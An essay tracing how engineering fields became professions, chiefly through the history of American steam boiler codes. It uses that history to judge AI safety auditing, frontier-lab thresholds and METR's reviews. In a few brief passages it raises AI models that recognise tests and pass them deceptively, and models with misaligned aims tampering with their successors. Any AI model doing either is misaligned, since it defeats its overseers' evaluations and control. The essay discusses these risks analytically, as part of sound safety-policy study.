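# How new engineering disciplines became professions, and what that predicts for AI safety

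## What makes an engineering field a profession

A profession is an occupation that controls who may enter it and how its members do the work, through training, shared rules and discipline. Medicine and law are the usual examples, and civil engineering is another. AI safety, the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, is not yet a profession. A law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 will require the largest AI developers to bring in competent independent auditors every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but no recognised auditing profession exists to supply them.

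### The terms

People in AI policy use several overlapping terms interchangeably, including *standard*. A standard is a consensus document on how to make, test or manage something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. For example, a committee of engineers, steelmakers and highway officials might agree on how much load the deck of a road bridge must bear and how to test the girders. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the people who check AI systems for a living, sorts standards into three types, and a bridge needs all three. A technical standard specifies the exact dimensions of a bolt, a safety standard sets the margin between the expected load and the load at which the deck fails, and a process standard specifies how the crew inspects its welds and records the results.

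A *code* is a standard, or a set of standards, written so that a government can adopt it as law. Once a state adopts a bridge code, a designer who departs from it faces legal consequences as well as the disapproval of colleagues.

*Certification* is a body's statement that a person, product or process meets a standard. A laboratory can certify the steel, and a welding institute can certify the welder. *Accreditation* is the approval of an organisation as competent to teach or to certify. An accreditor can approve the university that taught the designer, or the institute that certified the welder. A *licence* is permission from the state that a person must have to practise legally.

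People who talk about professionalising AI work tend to confuse certificates with licences. Training and certificates in AI auditing and governance already exist. Auditors can show a certificate to clients, but people without one can legally do the same audits.

### How occupations become professions

The sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. First, people start doing the work full time, such as by designing bridges for a living rather than alongside masonry or soldiering. Then a training school opens, and universities eventually take over the teaching. Practitioners form an association, which presses the state for a licence law that keeps out the untrained. A formal code of ethics comes last, with rules to restrain unscrupulous colleagues and protect clients.

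Wilensky's answer to the question in the title was no. Nursing, pharmacy, librarianship and school teaching were borderline cases, and advertising and funeral directing would go on claiming a professional status that nobody else recognised. Much of the reason is the kind of knowledge each occupation has. In a one-page retrospective in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) was surprised that readers had mostly cited the article's survey measures and its summary of received opinion. They had overlooked the idea Wilensky thought most original, that the strongest claim to exclusive control rests on knowledge that is neither so general that laymen share it nor so specific that somebody can program it. Long training makes sense only for knowledge between these extremes, which practitioners learn partly from books and partly through supervised practice. Everybody knows that a bridge should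 not fall down, and a computer can look up a load table, but an engineer needs years of experience to judge whether an odd crack in a girder matters.

AI safety has plenty of material that is too general or too routine to support a claim to professional authority. Any legislator can state the principle that companies should test a model before releasing it, and running a script for a fixed benchmark doesn't require a professional. The claim would have to rest on work between these extremes that requires judgement, such as deciding whether a model passed a test because it is safe or because it recognised the test.

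Wilensky also surveyed 490 professors, lawyers and engineers about their loyalties. The results suggested that working in a bureaucracy may weaken the service ideal, the commitment to put clients and the public first, more than it threatens professionals' autonomy. Many AI safety engineers work for the companies whose models they test. If the finding carries over, there is more reason to worry that they will come to share their managers' view of what an evaluation is for than that managers will dictate how to run it.

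Andrew Abbott, another American sociologist, rejected the idea of a fixed route. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott argued that professions form by competing for *jurisdiction*, the recognised right to diagnose, reason about and treat a certain kind of problem. When one occupation gains jurisdiction, a neighbouring one usually loses it. Abbott's best-known case is everyday personal unhappiness, which the clergy used to handle. Neurologists claimed it in the late nineteenth century, and psychiatrists then took it from them. Occupations press such claims in legislatures and courts, in public opinion and in the workplace, where the boundaries are much less clear than the law suggests. Architects, contractors or engineers might each have ended up with the final say on whether a bridge design is safe. On this view, occupations use schools, associations and licence laws to compete for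 jurisdiction, and the order in which these appear depends on the competition.

Wilensky attributed the irregular histories of newer occupations to power struggles and status striving, while Abbott treated struggle as the usual way professions develop. A follower of Wilensky would ask which step AI safety has reached, whereas a follower of Abbott would ask which other occupations claim the same work. The answer to the first question is roughly full-time work, some training and no licence. The second question seems more useful for AI safety, because lawyers, accountants, security testers and older kinds of safety engineer all have a plausible claim to part of the work.

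Both sociologists were explaining authority. Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in 1990 when a kind of work becomes engineering in the first place, and Misa (2025), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering*, sets out the answer. Work begins as craft. When people combine the craft with organised production, it becomes commercial practice. It becomes professional engineering only when science supplies results that practitioners can use again and again on new problems. Shaw offered two histories:

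| | Commercial practice | Science arrives | Professional engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering | Roman engineering, first century CE | Statics and strength of materials, around 1700 | Engineering properties of materials, 1750; complete analysis of bridges, 1850 |
| Chemical engineering | Leblanc process for making alkali, 1790 | Atomic theory, around 1800 | "Unit operations", 1890–1915 |

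Unit operations are steps such as distillation and filtration that recur across chemical plants, so an engineer can learn them once and combine them in any plant. Builders put up serviceable bridges for about seventeen centuries before they had the science to calculate in advance whether a new design would stand, and another century and a half passed before they could analyse a whole bridge. Shaw judged that software had reached the commercial stage only with the development methods of the 1980s and was "not yet a true engineering discipline".

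Shaw's scheme rests on only two histories, both success stories. It includes no craft that acquired its science and still failed to become engineering, so it cannot show that science is enough. Misa adds a reason for caution about such models. Leaders of software engineering have been unusually fond of stylised accounts of how engineering professions form, and the organisers of the 1968 conference that launched the field chose its name to be provocative. People can call a field engineering to claim status long before the name describes it accurately.

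### What AI safety engineers do, and how many there are

"AI safety engineering" today covers about six kinds of work. In *evaluations*, engineers measure what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it will give instructions for making dangerous chemicals. In *red-teaming*, testers pose as ill-intentioned users and try to make the system misbehave. *Alignment training* adjusts a model after its initial training, using examples of good answers or people's preferences between pairs of answers. When a model's work is too hard for people to judge directly, researchers are trying indirect supervision, such as having two copies of a model debate while a human decides who won. *Monitoring* uses filters to screen a released model's inputs and outputs. *Interpretability* researchers study a model's intermediate computations to work out how it reaches an answer. A *safety case* is a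 structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Some of this is reusable in Shaw's sense, since one benchmark can test dozens of models, but none of it yet does for AI what the theory of structures does for bridges. In early 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts, found that the best available techniques had large limitations and offered "no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" of the kind that other safety-critical fields have. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a reply to the report, cites that sentence as grounds for alarm.

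It is hard to say how many people work on AI safety. A 2025 tally of organisations found about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical work, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The tally included only 85 technical staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, an estimate based partly on their teams' published research. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. That was 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

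Some of the gap between 85 and 373 must be growth, but a jump that large within months mostly reflects different definitions of who counts. Replacing the tally's numbers for the companies with Olson's figure would give a field of about 1,400 people, but that estimate combines two dates and two definitions, so it is not very reliable. The true number is probably higher, because the tally covered organisations that present themselves as doing AI safety and missed many university researchers who work on the same problems under another name.

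A fuller count is on the way. In spring 2026 a contractor mapped the whole field for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the difficulties. One person was listed in senior positions at four organisations. A programme for young researchers devoted perhaps 10–25% of its effort to AI and the rest to problems such as climate and global health, and the contractor saw no natural way to count its staff. An established profession has a register that shows who belongs to it.

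In the 2025 tally, the largest groups outside the companies were in government and research non-profits: about 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, about 50 at the European AI Office, and about 40 each at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies policy, and Apart Research, which does technical work. Published research has grown faster than any of the headcounts. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Because the conferences also grew, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to nearly 1,300.

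A field that grows this fast has few veterans. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field's main constraint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. Automation was making matters worse by raising the standard for human newcomers' contributions. Given Wilensky's finding, the lack of supervisors is a problem, because a profession uses supervised practice to pass on the knowledge that nobody can write down.

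### Whether it is engineering at all

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a very broad definition: research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject several rival definitions, including one they call the Engineering Conception, on which work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineering is an established field whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini interpret the Engineering Conception as a claim about methods because the word "engineering" would add nothing if the claim were only that both fields want less harm.

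Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the definition leaves out work that aims to reduce harm but does not use engineering methods. Examples include theoretical arguments that advanced systems would tend to accumulate resources, attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe, philosophical work on what alignment means, and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. A field's boundaries also influence which researchers read each other's work and which experts governments listen to, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on bias and privacy to have a voice alongside researchers on catastrophe.

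This argument is persuasive for a field of research but much weaker for a profession, which needs a narrower boundary. Bridge designers need a licence, but physicists who study metal fatigue do not, even though their research is relevant to bridges. AI safety could stay as broad as the two philosophers wish while a much smaller group within it, the people who sign off on systems, became a profession with engineering methods at its core.

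Some safety engineers think that AI safety has hardly begun to use the right methods. Dobbe writes from the tradition of *system safety*, which the engineer Nancy Leveson helped to found and which combines analysis, design and management to deal with hazards. In that tradition, safety belongs to the whole arrangement of software, operators, users and organisational goals, and no single component can be safe on its own. A bridge made of sound steel, for example, is unsafe if the highway agency sends heavier lorries across it than the designer allowed for. Dobbe argues that AI researchers have mistaken the reliability of the model for the safety of the system.

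The two critiques classify the same work in opposite ways. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list research on robustness and anomaly detection among the clear examples of safety engineering inside AI, because it estimates and improves the reliability of components. Dobbe thinks it is a mistake to count work as safety engineering for that reason. The survey by Silva and Oduro partly supports Dobbe. It found that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of papers on AI ethics. The figure for automated metrics is stronger evidence than the gap in harms, because the models that classified the papers worked from titles and abstracts, and their instructions put discrimination and loss of privacy under ethics from the start.

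Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. An engineer can vouch for a bridge because somebody has stated the load it must carry, but nobody can state the equivalent for a system that people may use for anything. This is a serious difficulty for any would-be profession, though some hazards depend very little on the setting. An evaluator can find out before release whether a model will help any user make a nerve agent, without knowing who the customers will be.

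Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a harsher accusation, which they call "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have adopted terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and redefined them until little of the original method remains. The most important loss, in their view, is a threshold for acceptable risk. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found the formal analysis of risk and who asked how safe is safe enough. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living. Starr also thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers now do both.

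Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military use, where their argument is strongest because defence systems already have thresholds to meet. A developer of civilian AI could fairly reply that no public body has set a numerical target, and Khlaaf and West fault governments for this. Their point about roles holds in both cases. An engineering code sets a minimum safety margin for a bridge, and the designer is responsible for meeting it.

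The same disagreements turn up among people who already sell AI assurance, the business of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system or its developer can be trusted. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and other experts. The interviewees agreed that a professional should have technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each and who should certify it. They did not think certification alone would fix the field, and expected it to become a profession mainly through regulation and market forces.

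That expectation can be tested against history. Earlier engineering fields became professions through five mechanisms: written codes, a core curriculum, licences for individuals, a legal standard of care (the level of caution against which courts judge negligence) and inspection by outsiders. Not every field acquired all five, and in some fields people campaigned for one for decades and failed. The question for each mechanism is therefore what led fields to adopt it.

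## How a safety code gets written and enforced: steam boilers

Almost a century passed between the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat, in 1816, and the first national code for building boilers, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 1915. In between, Congress tried inspection without technical rules, then with them, and insurers built their own system. Boilers are a good case for studying what makes a field write a code, because they exploded often throughout the period, but for most of it the explosions were not enough to produce one.

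### Steamboats and the first laws

A boiler bursts when the steam inside pushes harder than the weakest plate or seam can bear. Steamboat builders on the western rivers favoured high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of fuel and little capital or skilled labour. According to Invention and Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters in the three decades after 1816, and 45 blew up in the rest of the country.

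Engineers disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought cold water pumped into an overheated boiler turned to steam so violently that it burst the shell. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about sixty people, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate. Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying the problem, and he offered it money. The Institute asked for about $1,500, and its grant was the first the federal government had made for private research.

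The Institute's team built two small boilers, one of them a glass cylinder that let them compare the gauge reading with the true water level. Injecting water into a boiler full of overheated steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further. They also showed that the water did not break down into gases. In an abandoned quarry, they gradually raised the pressure in a boiler until it burst, which disproved the rivermen's belief that only a sudden surge was dangerous. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how heat weakened iron, steel and copper. The Institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended regular inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

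Congress did nothing with the reports until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed at least 150 people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law that July. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who examined each boiler every six months and certified whether it was "sound and fit for use". The act set no pressure limit and required no test of soundness. The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars a visit. Congress otherwise relied on punishment. Courts had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose negligence caused a death faced up to ten years' hard labour.

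The act failed on both counts. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), an economic study of the western rivers, describes inspections that were often perfunctory and sometimes fraudulent. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven more explosions, which killed over 700 people, in the eight months before Congress tried again. That death toll may be too high, because the rates that Langlois and colleagues calculate imply about 240 deaths in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened.

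The Steamboat Act of 1852 set numerical limits on boiler pressure. Congress chose a reference boiler, 42 inches across with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, and capped its pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with that one. Once a year they also filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working limit. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits in this test instead of exploding. Iron makers had to stamp each plate with their name, the place of manufacture and the quality of the iron, and anyone who forged a stamp risked two years in prison.

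Inspectors now examined the engineers who ran the engines, issued them one-year licences, and could revoke a licence for negligence. States began licensing the engineers who design things later, and separately. Nine supervising inspectors, each paid $1,500 a year by the government, oversaw the local inspectors.

Much of the industry wanted this law. Owners on the western rivers had asked the government to take over the cost of inspections, and they had also pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing solved a collective problem for the owners by preventing any of them from undercutting careful rivals with cheap, unqualified engineers. Congress also made a concession to the owners by dropping the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

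Some of the opposition came from working engineers. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, a University of Maryland thesis, traces how they resisted the Evans Patent Safety Guard, a device that the Treasury introduced under the act. The act also exempted some boats. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, published the following year, lists ferries, tugs and all steamers under 150 tons.

### What the 1852 act achieved

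Langlois and colleagues combined corrected lists of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled. Averaging their yearly rates over longer periods gives this picture for the western rivers:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1832 | 43 | 303 |
| 1833–1842 | 18 | 192 |
| 1843–1852 | 9 | 89 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 | 28 |

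The explosion rate was already halving about every ten years before any effective law existed. After 1852 it fell by three-quarters. In the statistical model that Langlois and colleagues fitted, the 1838 act made no detectable difference and the 1852 act made a large one. They projected from the earlier trend that there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 without the 1852 act, but the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 3.7, while the actual rate was still 2.2. On these figures, the act brought forward by several years an improvement that was already partly under way.

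The estimate uses only eight years of data from after the act, and when the economists reran the analysis as if the law had taken effect in 1854 or 1856, they found a weaker effect for those years too. Another weakness is that many boats installed a new kind of pump in the years just before 1852. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fire going, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated. The new pump, called the "doctor", ran separately and kept feeding the boiler while the boat stood still. Pumps alone can't easily explain the sharp break after 1852, though, and the yearly water test is the most likely reason for it. The 1838 act also required inspections, but inspectors had no standard to measure a boiler against.

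### Insurers and the Brockton explosion

Federal law covered boilers on steamboats but not in factories. By 1890 about 100,000 boilers were in service in the United States, and the typical working pressure had risen from 30 psi in 1850 to 80. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 explosions in 1880, the year engineers founded the society, and more than 2,000 over its first decade. That is at least one explosion a year for every 500 boilers.

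Insurers were the first to inspect factory boilers systematically. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut soon after the Civil War, insured boilers against explosions and sent its own inspectors to check them. Under the 1838 act, boat owners paid inspectors by the visit, so an inspector lost nothing by passing a bad boiler. Hartford had a reason to be strict, because it might have to pay for the damage if a boiler it passed exploded. But it could inspect only its customers' boilers, and nobody was required to buy its insurance.

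On the morning of 20 March 1905, an old boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which employed more than 400 people. The factory was using the old boiler while a newer one was under maintenance. The old boiler shot up through three floors and the roof, and the building collapsed. Burning coals and broken gas pipes set fire to the wreckage with people trapped inside, and 58 people died.

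Histories of the disaster disagree on its date and the number of people injured. ASME's accounts date it to 10 March. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which Hartford Steam Boiler printed in its magazine, The Locomotive, the month after the disaster, gives 20 March, as does the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). The later date is almost certainly right, because the magazine calls the day a Monday and 10 March 1905 was a Friday. ASME puts the number of injured at 117, but other counts differ.

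According to ASME's *145 Years and Counting*, no state had a legal code for boilers before the Brockton explosion. Massachusetts then appointed a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. (*The True Harnessing of Steam*, also from ASME, credits ASME with assembling the board, which is less likely because the board's job was to write state law.) The rules were short. They capped cast-iron boilers at 25 psi, for example, and covered details such as plugs and rivets. Other states and cities wrote their own conflicting rules, so a manufacturer that sold across state lines might have to build the same boiler in several ways.

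For ninety years, explosions had given the public a reason to want rules. Manufacturers now had their own reason to want a single set, because the existing rules conflicted.

### Writing the code

ASME appointed a committee in September 1911 to draft standard specifications for boilers. The committee finished its main report, the 1914 edition, in time for publication in early 1915.

Some manufacturers objected to any limit on steam pressure, and some engineers found the draft too complicated or too close to regulation. Railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements for locomotives. The most bitter opponent was John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business. In 1914 he wrote to ASME to protest against "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

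The committee dealt with most of this opposition by giving the objectors seats on its advisory committee. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), a draft regulation that reprints the whole code, lists the advisory committee's 17 engineers by the interest each represented. About half represented manufacturers, often those of one type of boiler, such as water-tube or steel heating boilers. Four came from ASME's railroad sub-committee, two represented boiler users and one represented insurers. All 17 approved the final text.

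They could agree partly because the committee limited what the code changed. The code covered stationary boilers but not locomotives. Its separate part on boilers already in use ran to about five pages, compared with more than eighty for new ones. In its covering letter the committee assured ASME that the rules "will not entail undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". It also asked for a permanent committee that would meet at least every two years, hear all interested parties and revise the rules as the technology changed.

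The drawback of this approach is that a code close to existing practice mostly forces the worst manufacturers up to the level of the others and leaves older, riskier equipment running. The boiler that destroyed the Grover factory was old. But a stricter code without the manufacturers' support might have failed like the Franklin Institute's recommendations, which Congress ignored for two years and then mostly left out of its first law.

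### The pressure rule, worked through

The most important rule in the code fixes how much pressure a boiler may carry:

**allowed pressure = (tensile strength × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius × safety factor)**

Tensile strength is the pull, in pounds per square inch, at which the steel tears. Joint efficiency is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of that of solid plate. The safety factor is the pressure at which the boiler is expected to burst divided by the maximum pressure at which the owner may run it.

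In a one-inch length of a boiler's cylindrical shell, steam pushes the two halves of the ring apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. Two strips of plate hold the halves together, and each can bear a force equal to its thickness times the tensile strength. The shell therefore bursts when pressure × 2 × radius equals 2 × thickness × strength, or when the pressure reaches strength × thickness ÷ radius. The allowable pressure is this bursting pressure multiplied by the joint efficiency, to allow for the seam, and divided by the safety factor, to leave a margin.

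Suppose an inspector is checking a boiler with a radius of 36 inches. Its plates are half an inch thick, with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi, and its seam has an efficiency of 0.85. The inspector multiplies strength, thickness and seam efficiency to get 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 23,375, then divides by the radius to get an estimated bursting pressure of about 650 psi. Dividing that by a safety factor of 5 gives an allowed pressure of about 130 psi.

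Paragraph 180 of the code defines these same inputs and sets the safety factor for new boilers at 5. The formula is still in use. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2012) gives it for boilers from before July 1983, with an assumed strength of 55,000 psi when the strength of the steel is unknown.

The joint efficiency looks like the one input that calls for expertise, but the code reduces it to arithmetic as well. A seam can fail in several ways, and the inspector calculates the strength of each and takes the lowest. The appendix works through the simplest seam, in which two quarter-inch plates overlap and a single row of rivets joins them, one rivet every 1⅝ inches. For each such length:

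- the solid plate would hold 22,343 pounds;
- the strip of plate between two rivet holes would tear at 12,890;
- the rivet would shear at 16,332;
- the plate in front of the rivet would crush at 16,328.

The seam would fail by tearing first, so its efficiency is 12,890 ÷ 22,343, or 0.576. In the appendix, a seam with cover strips on both sides reaches 0.82 with two rows of rivets and 0.875 with three, so 0.85 is a realistic figure for a good seam. The code forbids overlapping seams along the length of any shell more than 36 inches across and requires cover strips instead.

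Boiler standards had become much stricter since the steamboat laws. The 1852 act allowed a boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates to run at 110 psi. For the same boiler made of 55,000-psi steel with the single-riveted overlapping seam from the appendix, the 1914 formula would have allowed about 75 psi, and the code banned such seams on boilers that wide anyway.

An inspector can apply this rule without judging whether the designer was competent. The steel mill stamps the tensile strength on the plate. The inspector measures the thickness, the radius and the rivets, and looks up the safety factor. Two inspectors should get the same answer, and an owner who disagrees can check the calculation. In 1838, an owner could only dispute the inspector's opinion, and could presumably find another inspector who would give a more favorable one.

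Only the safety factor needs judgement, because it can't be measured from the boiler. The factor of 5 allows for everything the formula leaves out, such as hidden flaws, corrosion and careless firing. The committee chose it once for everybody, and the rules set a higher factor where less is known. California's draft orders required at least 5.5 for an overlap-seam boiler of uncertain age, and 6 for a new boiler without ASME's stamp. By Wilensky's test, the pressure rule is a poor basis for a profession's authority because it is specific enough for somebody to program. The engineers' authority had moved to the committee that chose the factor and revised the rules.

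### From a society's book to law

ASME could not make anyone follow its code, but states could by adopting it. This took little drafting in California, where the Commission's draft orders made the 1914 code "a part of these Orders" and changed ten of its paragraphs, all about boilers already in use. The state also added rules the design code lacked, on who inspects boilers, how often, and what happens to those that fail.

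An inspector would examine every boiler covered by the orders inside and out each year and issue a certificate stating the permitted pressure. The owner would post the certificate under glass in the boiler room. No one could run the boiler above that pressure or tamper with its safety valve. Inspectors had to pass a state examination, and their own certificates lapsed when they left the employer for whom they had qualified.

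An insurance company's inspections replaced California's own if its inspectors held state certificates and followed the state's rules. The company had to send the state a copy of each annual report within 21 days. If it refused or cancelled cover for a boiler, it had to tell the state at once and give its reasons. This arrangement gave California experienced inspectors at little cost and alerted it to boilers that insurers thought too dangerous to cover.

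The orders gave manufacturers a strong reason to join. A builder who followed the code could put ASME's stamp on the boiler. An unstamped boiler could enter California only after a joint inspection by the state and another certified inspector, and only with a safety factor of at least 6. For the six-foot boiler in the example above, the allowed pressure would have dropped from 130 psi to 108, so a buyer would have got a sixth less pressure from the same steel.

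A state that had adopted the code could still refuse to trust an inspector from the state where the boiler was made. After the First World War, the states' chief inspectors set up the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which examines and commissions inspectors to a common standard and registers the boilers they have checked and stamped. An inspector could then check a boiler once, at the factory, and other states could accept the result.

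By ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted its boiler code. Appendix A-1 of New York's labour code still contains the 1914 rules on riveted joints, almost word for word. Federal regulators have also adopted ASME codes by citing them in regulations, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, a transport regulation gives the 1943 edition of ASME's *Code for Unfired Pressure Vessels* the force of law.

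The first edition of the boiler code had 114 small pages, and by 2001 the code had more than 16,000 large ones. Some of that growth reflects new equipment, especially nuclear plants, but it also suggests that a code always needs further work. Over 800 volunteers maintain the code, including metallurgists, chemists and civil engineers.

### How much of the improvement was the code

Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure vessels, describes catastrophic explosions as extremely rare today and much more frequent in the nineteenth century. ASME calls the safety record of vessels built to its code outstanding. Neither source gives yearly figures to compare with the 2,000 explosions of the 1880s, so although factory boiler explosions clearly became less common, it is unclear how much of the decline was due to the code.

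Several other changes over the same decades would each have reduced deaths even without a code. Steel became stronger and more uniform. Welding replaced riveting, which eliminated the weak line of rivet holes that the joint-efficiency calculation accounts for. Electric motors let factories buy power from distant generating stations, so fewer workers were near a boiler.

Better welding and steel were not wholly separate from the code, however. A welded seam can have flaws that are invisible from outside, and codes set the conditions under which builders could use welding. Iowa limits old boilers to 15 psi unless the builder X-rayed and stress-relieved the welds. Good steel helps only if the buyer knows it is good, which requires an honest stamp on the plate. States adopted the code at different dates, so comparing early and late adopters could in principle separate the code's effect from the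 technology's. Until somebody does that, the steamboat figures are the better evidence. They support the moderate claim that measurable rules, and inspectors whose pay did not depend on the owner, sped up an improvement that practical engineers had already begun.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Nancy Leveson, whose system-safety tradition Dobbe drew on, was among the first to apply this history to computing. In a 1992 keynote to the main software engineering conference, published in 1994 as *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, she compared the software of the day with early steam power. In both cases a useful and dangerous technology had spread before engineers understood it well enough to make it safe. She thought that computers had caused few accidents so far because designers had been cautious about letting them control dangerous machinery, and that commercial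 pressure was weakening that caution.

Misa describes three cases in which safety depended on software. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, had a nuclear shutdown system that ran on about 6,000 lines of software, few enough for engineers to verify. The Sizewell B reactor in England used 100,000 lines for both control and emergency shutdown. That was too many to check with the available methods, and combining the two functions broke the rule that a reactor's shutdown system should be independent of its control system. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave patients massive overdoses, and four of them died.

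Leveson concluded that safer software would come from a better understanding of the scientific foundations of the craft. The boiler history supports this only in part. The Franklin Institute had cleared up the worst misconceptions by 1836, but the ASME code arrived 79 years later. The code's central formula is elementary mechanics, which did not take most of a century to work out. The code also needed a body that manufacturers, users and insurers would all work with, and states willing to make its rules law, and for much of that time these were missing. The science also spread slowly. The Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Patent Office circulated long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

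Software is also harder to write a safety code for than boilers. The pressure rule works because a boiler's strength depends on a few things that an inspector can measure from outside, and because a slightly thinner plate makes a slightly weaker boiler. Software has no equivalent of plate thickness. One wrong line among 100,000 can cause a failure, while removing a thousand others may make no difference. A safety factor of 5 therefore has no obvious meaning for software, which may be why Leveson's examples focus on keeping the critical part small enough to verify and keeping an independent mechanism that can stop the machine.

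## What AI safety has in place of a code

California's inspectors had figures to check boilers against, but an inspector in December 2026 would have none for an AI model. Developers work under their own safety frameworks, state laws that require them to publish those frameworks, management standards, a European code of practice and a voluntary agreement with the White House. Nearly all of these let the developer decide how much risk is too much.

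### One threshold, from test to consequence

A safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes for itself, stating which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. One of its thresholds concerns models that can do AI research. Such a model might speed up development so much that people couldn't check the results in time, and if it had bad aims, it would have many chances to tamper with its successors.

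Anthropic initially set the threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and tested for this with automatically scored research tasks. By February 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.6 scored so close to the top that the tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

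In August 2026 Anthropic reworded the threshold in more detail. It concluded that its models still fell short, though with less confidence than before, according to a news report on Webull, a share-trading platform. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz highlights a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

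METR then spent weeks with Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two inspectors who apply the boiler formula disagree only if one of them has measured badly, but METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold after looking at much the same evidence. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations anyway.

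Under the older policy, crossing the threshold required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice version, described such cases as uncharted territory for the field.

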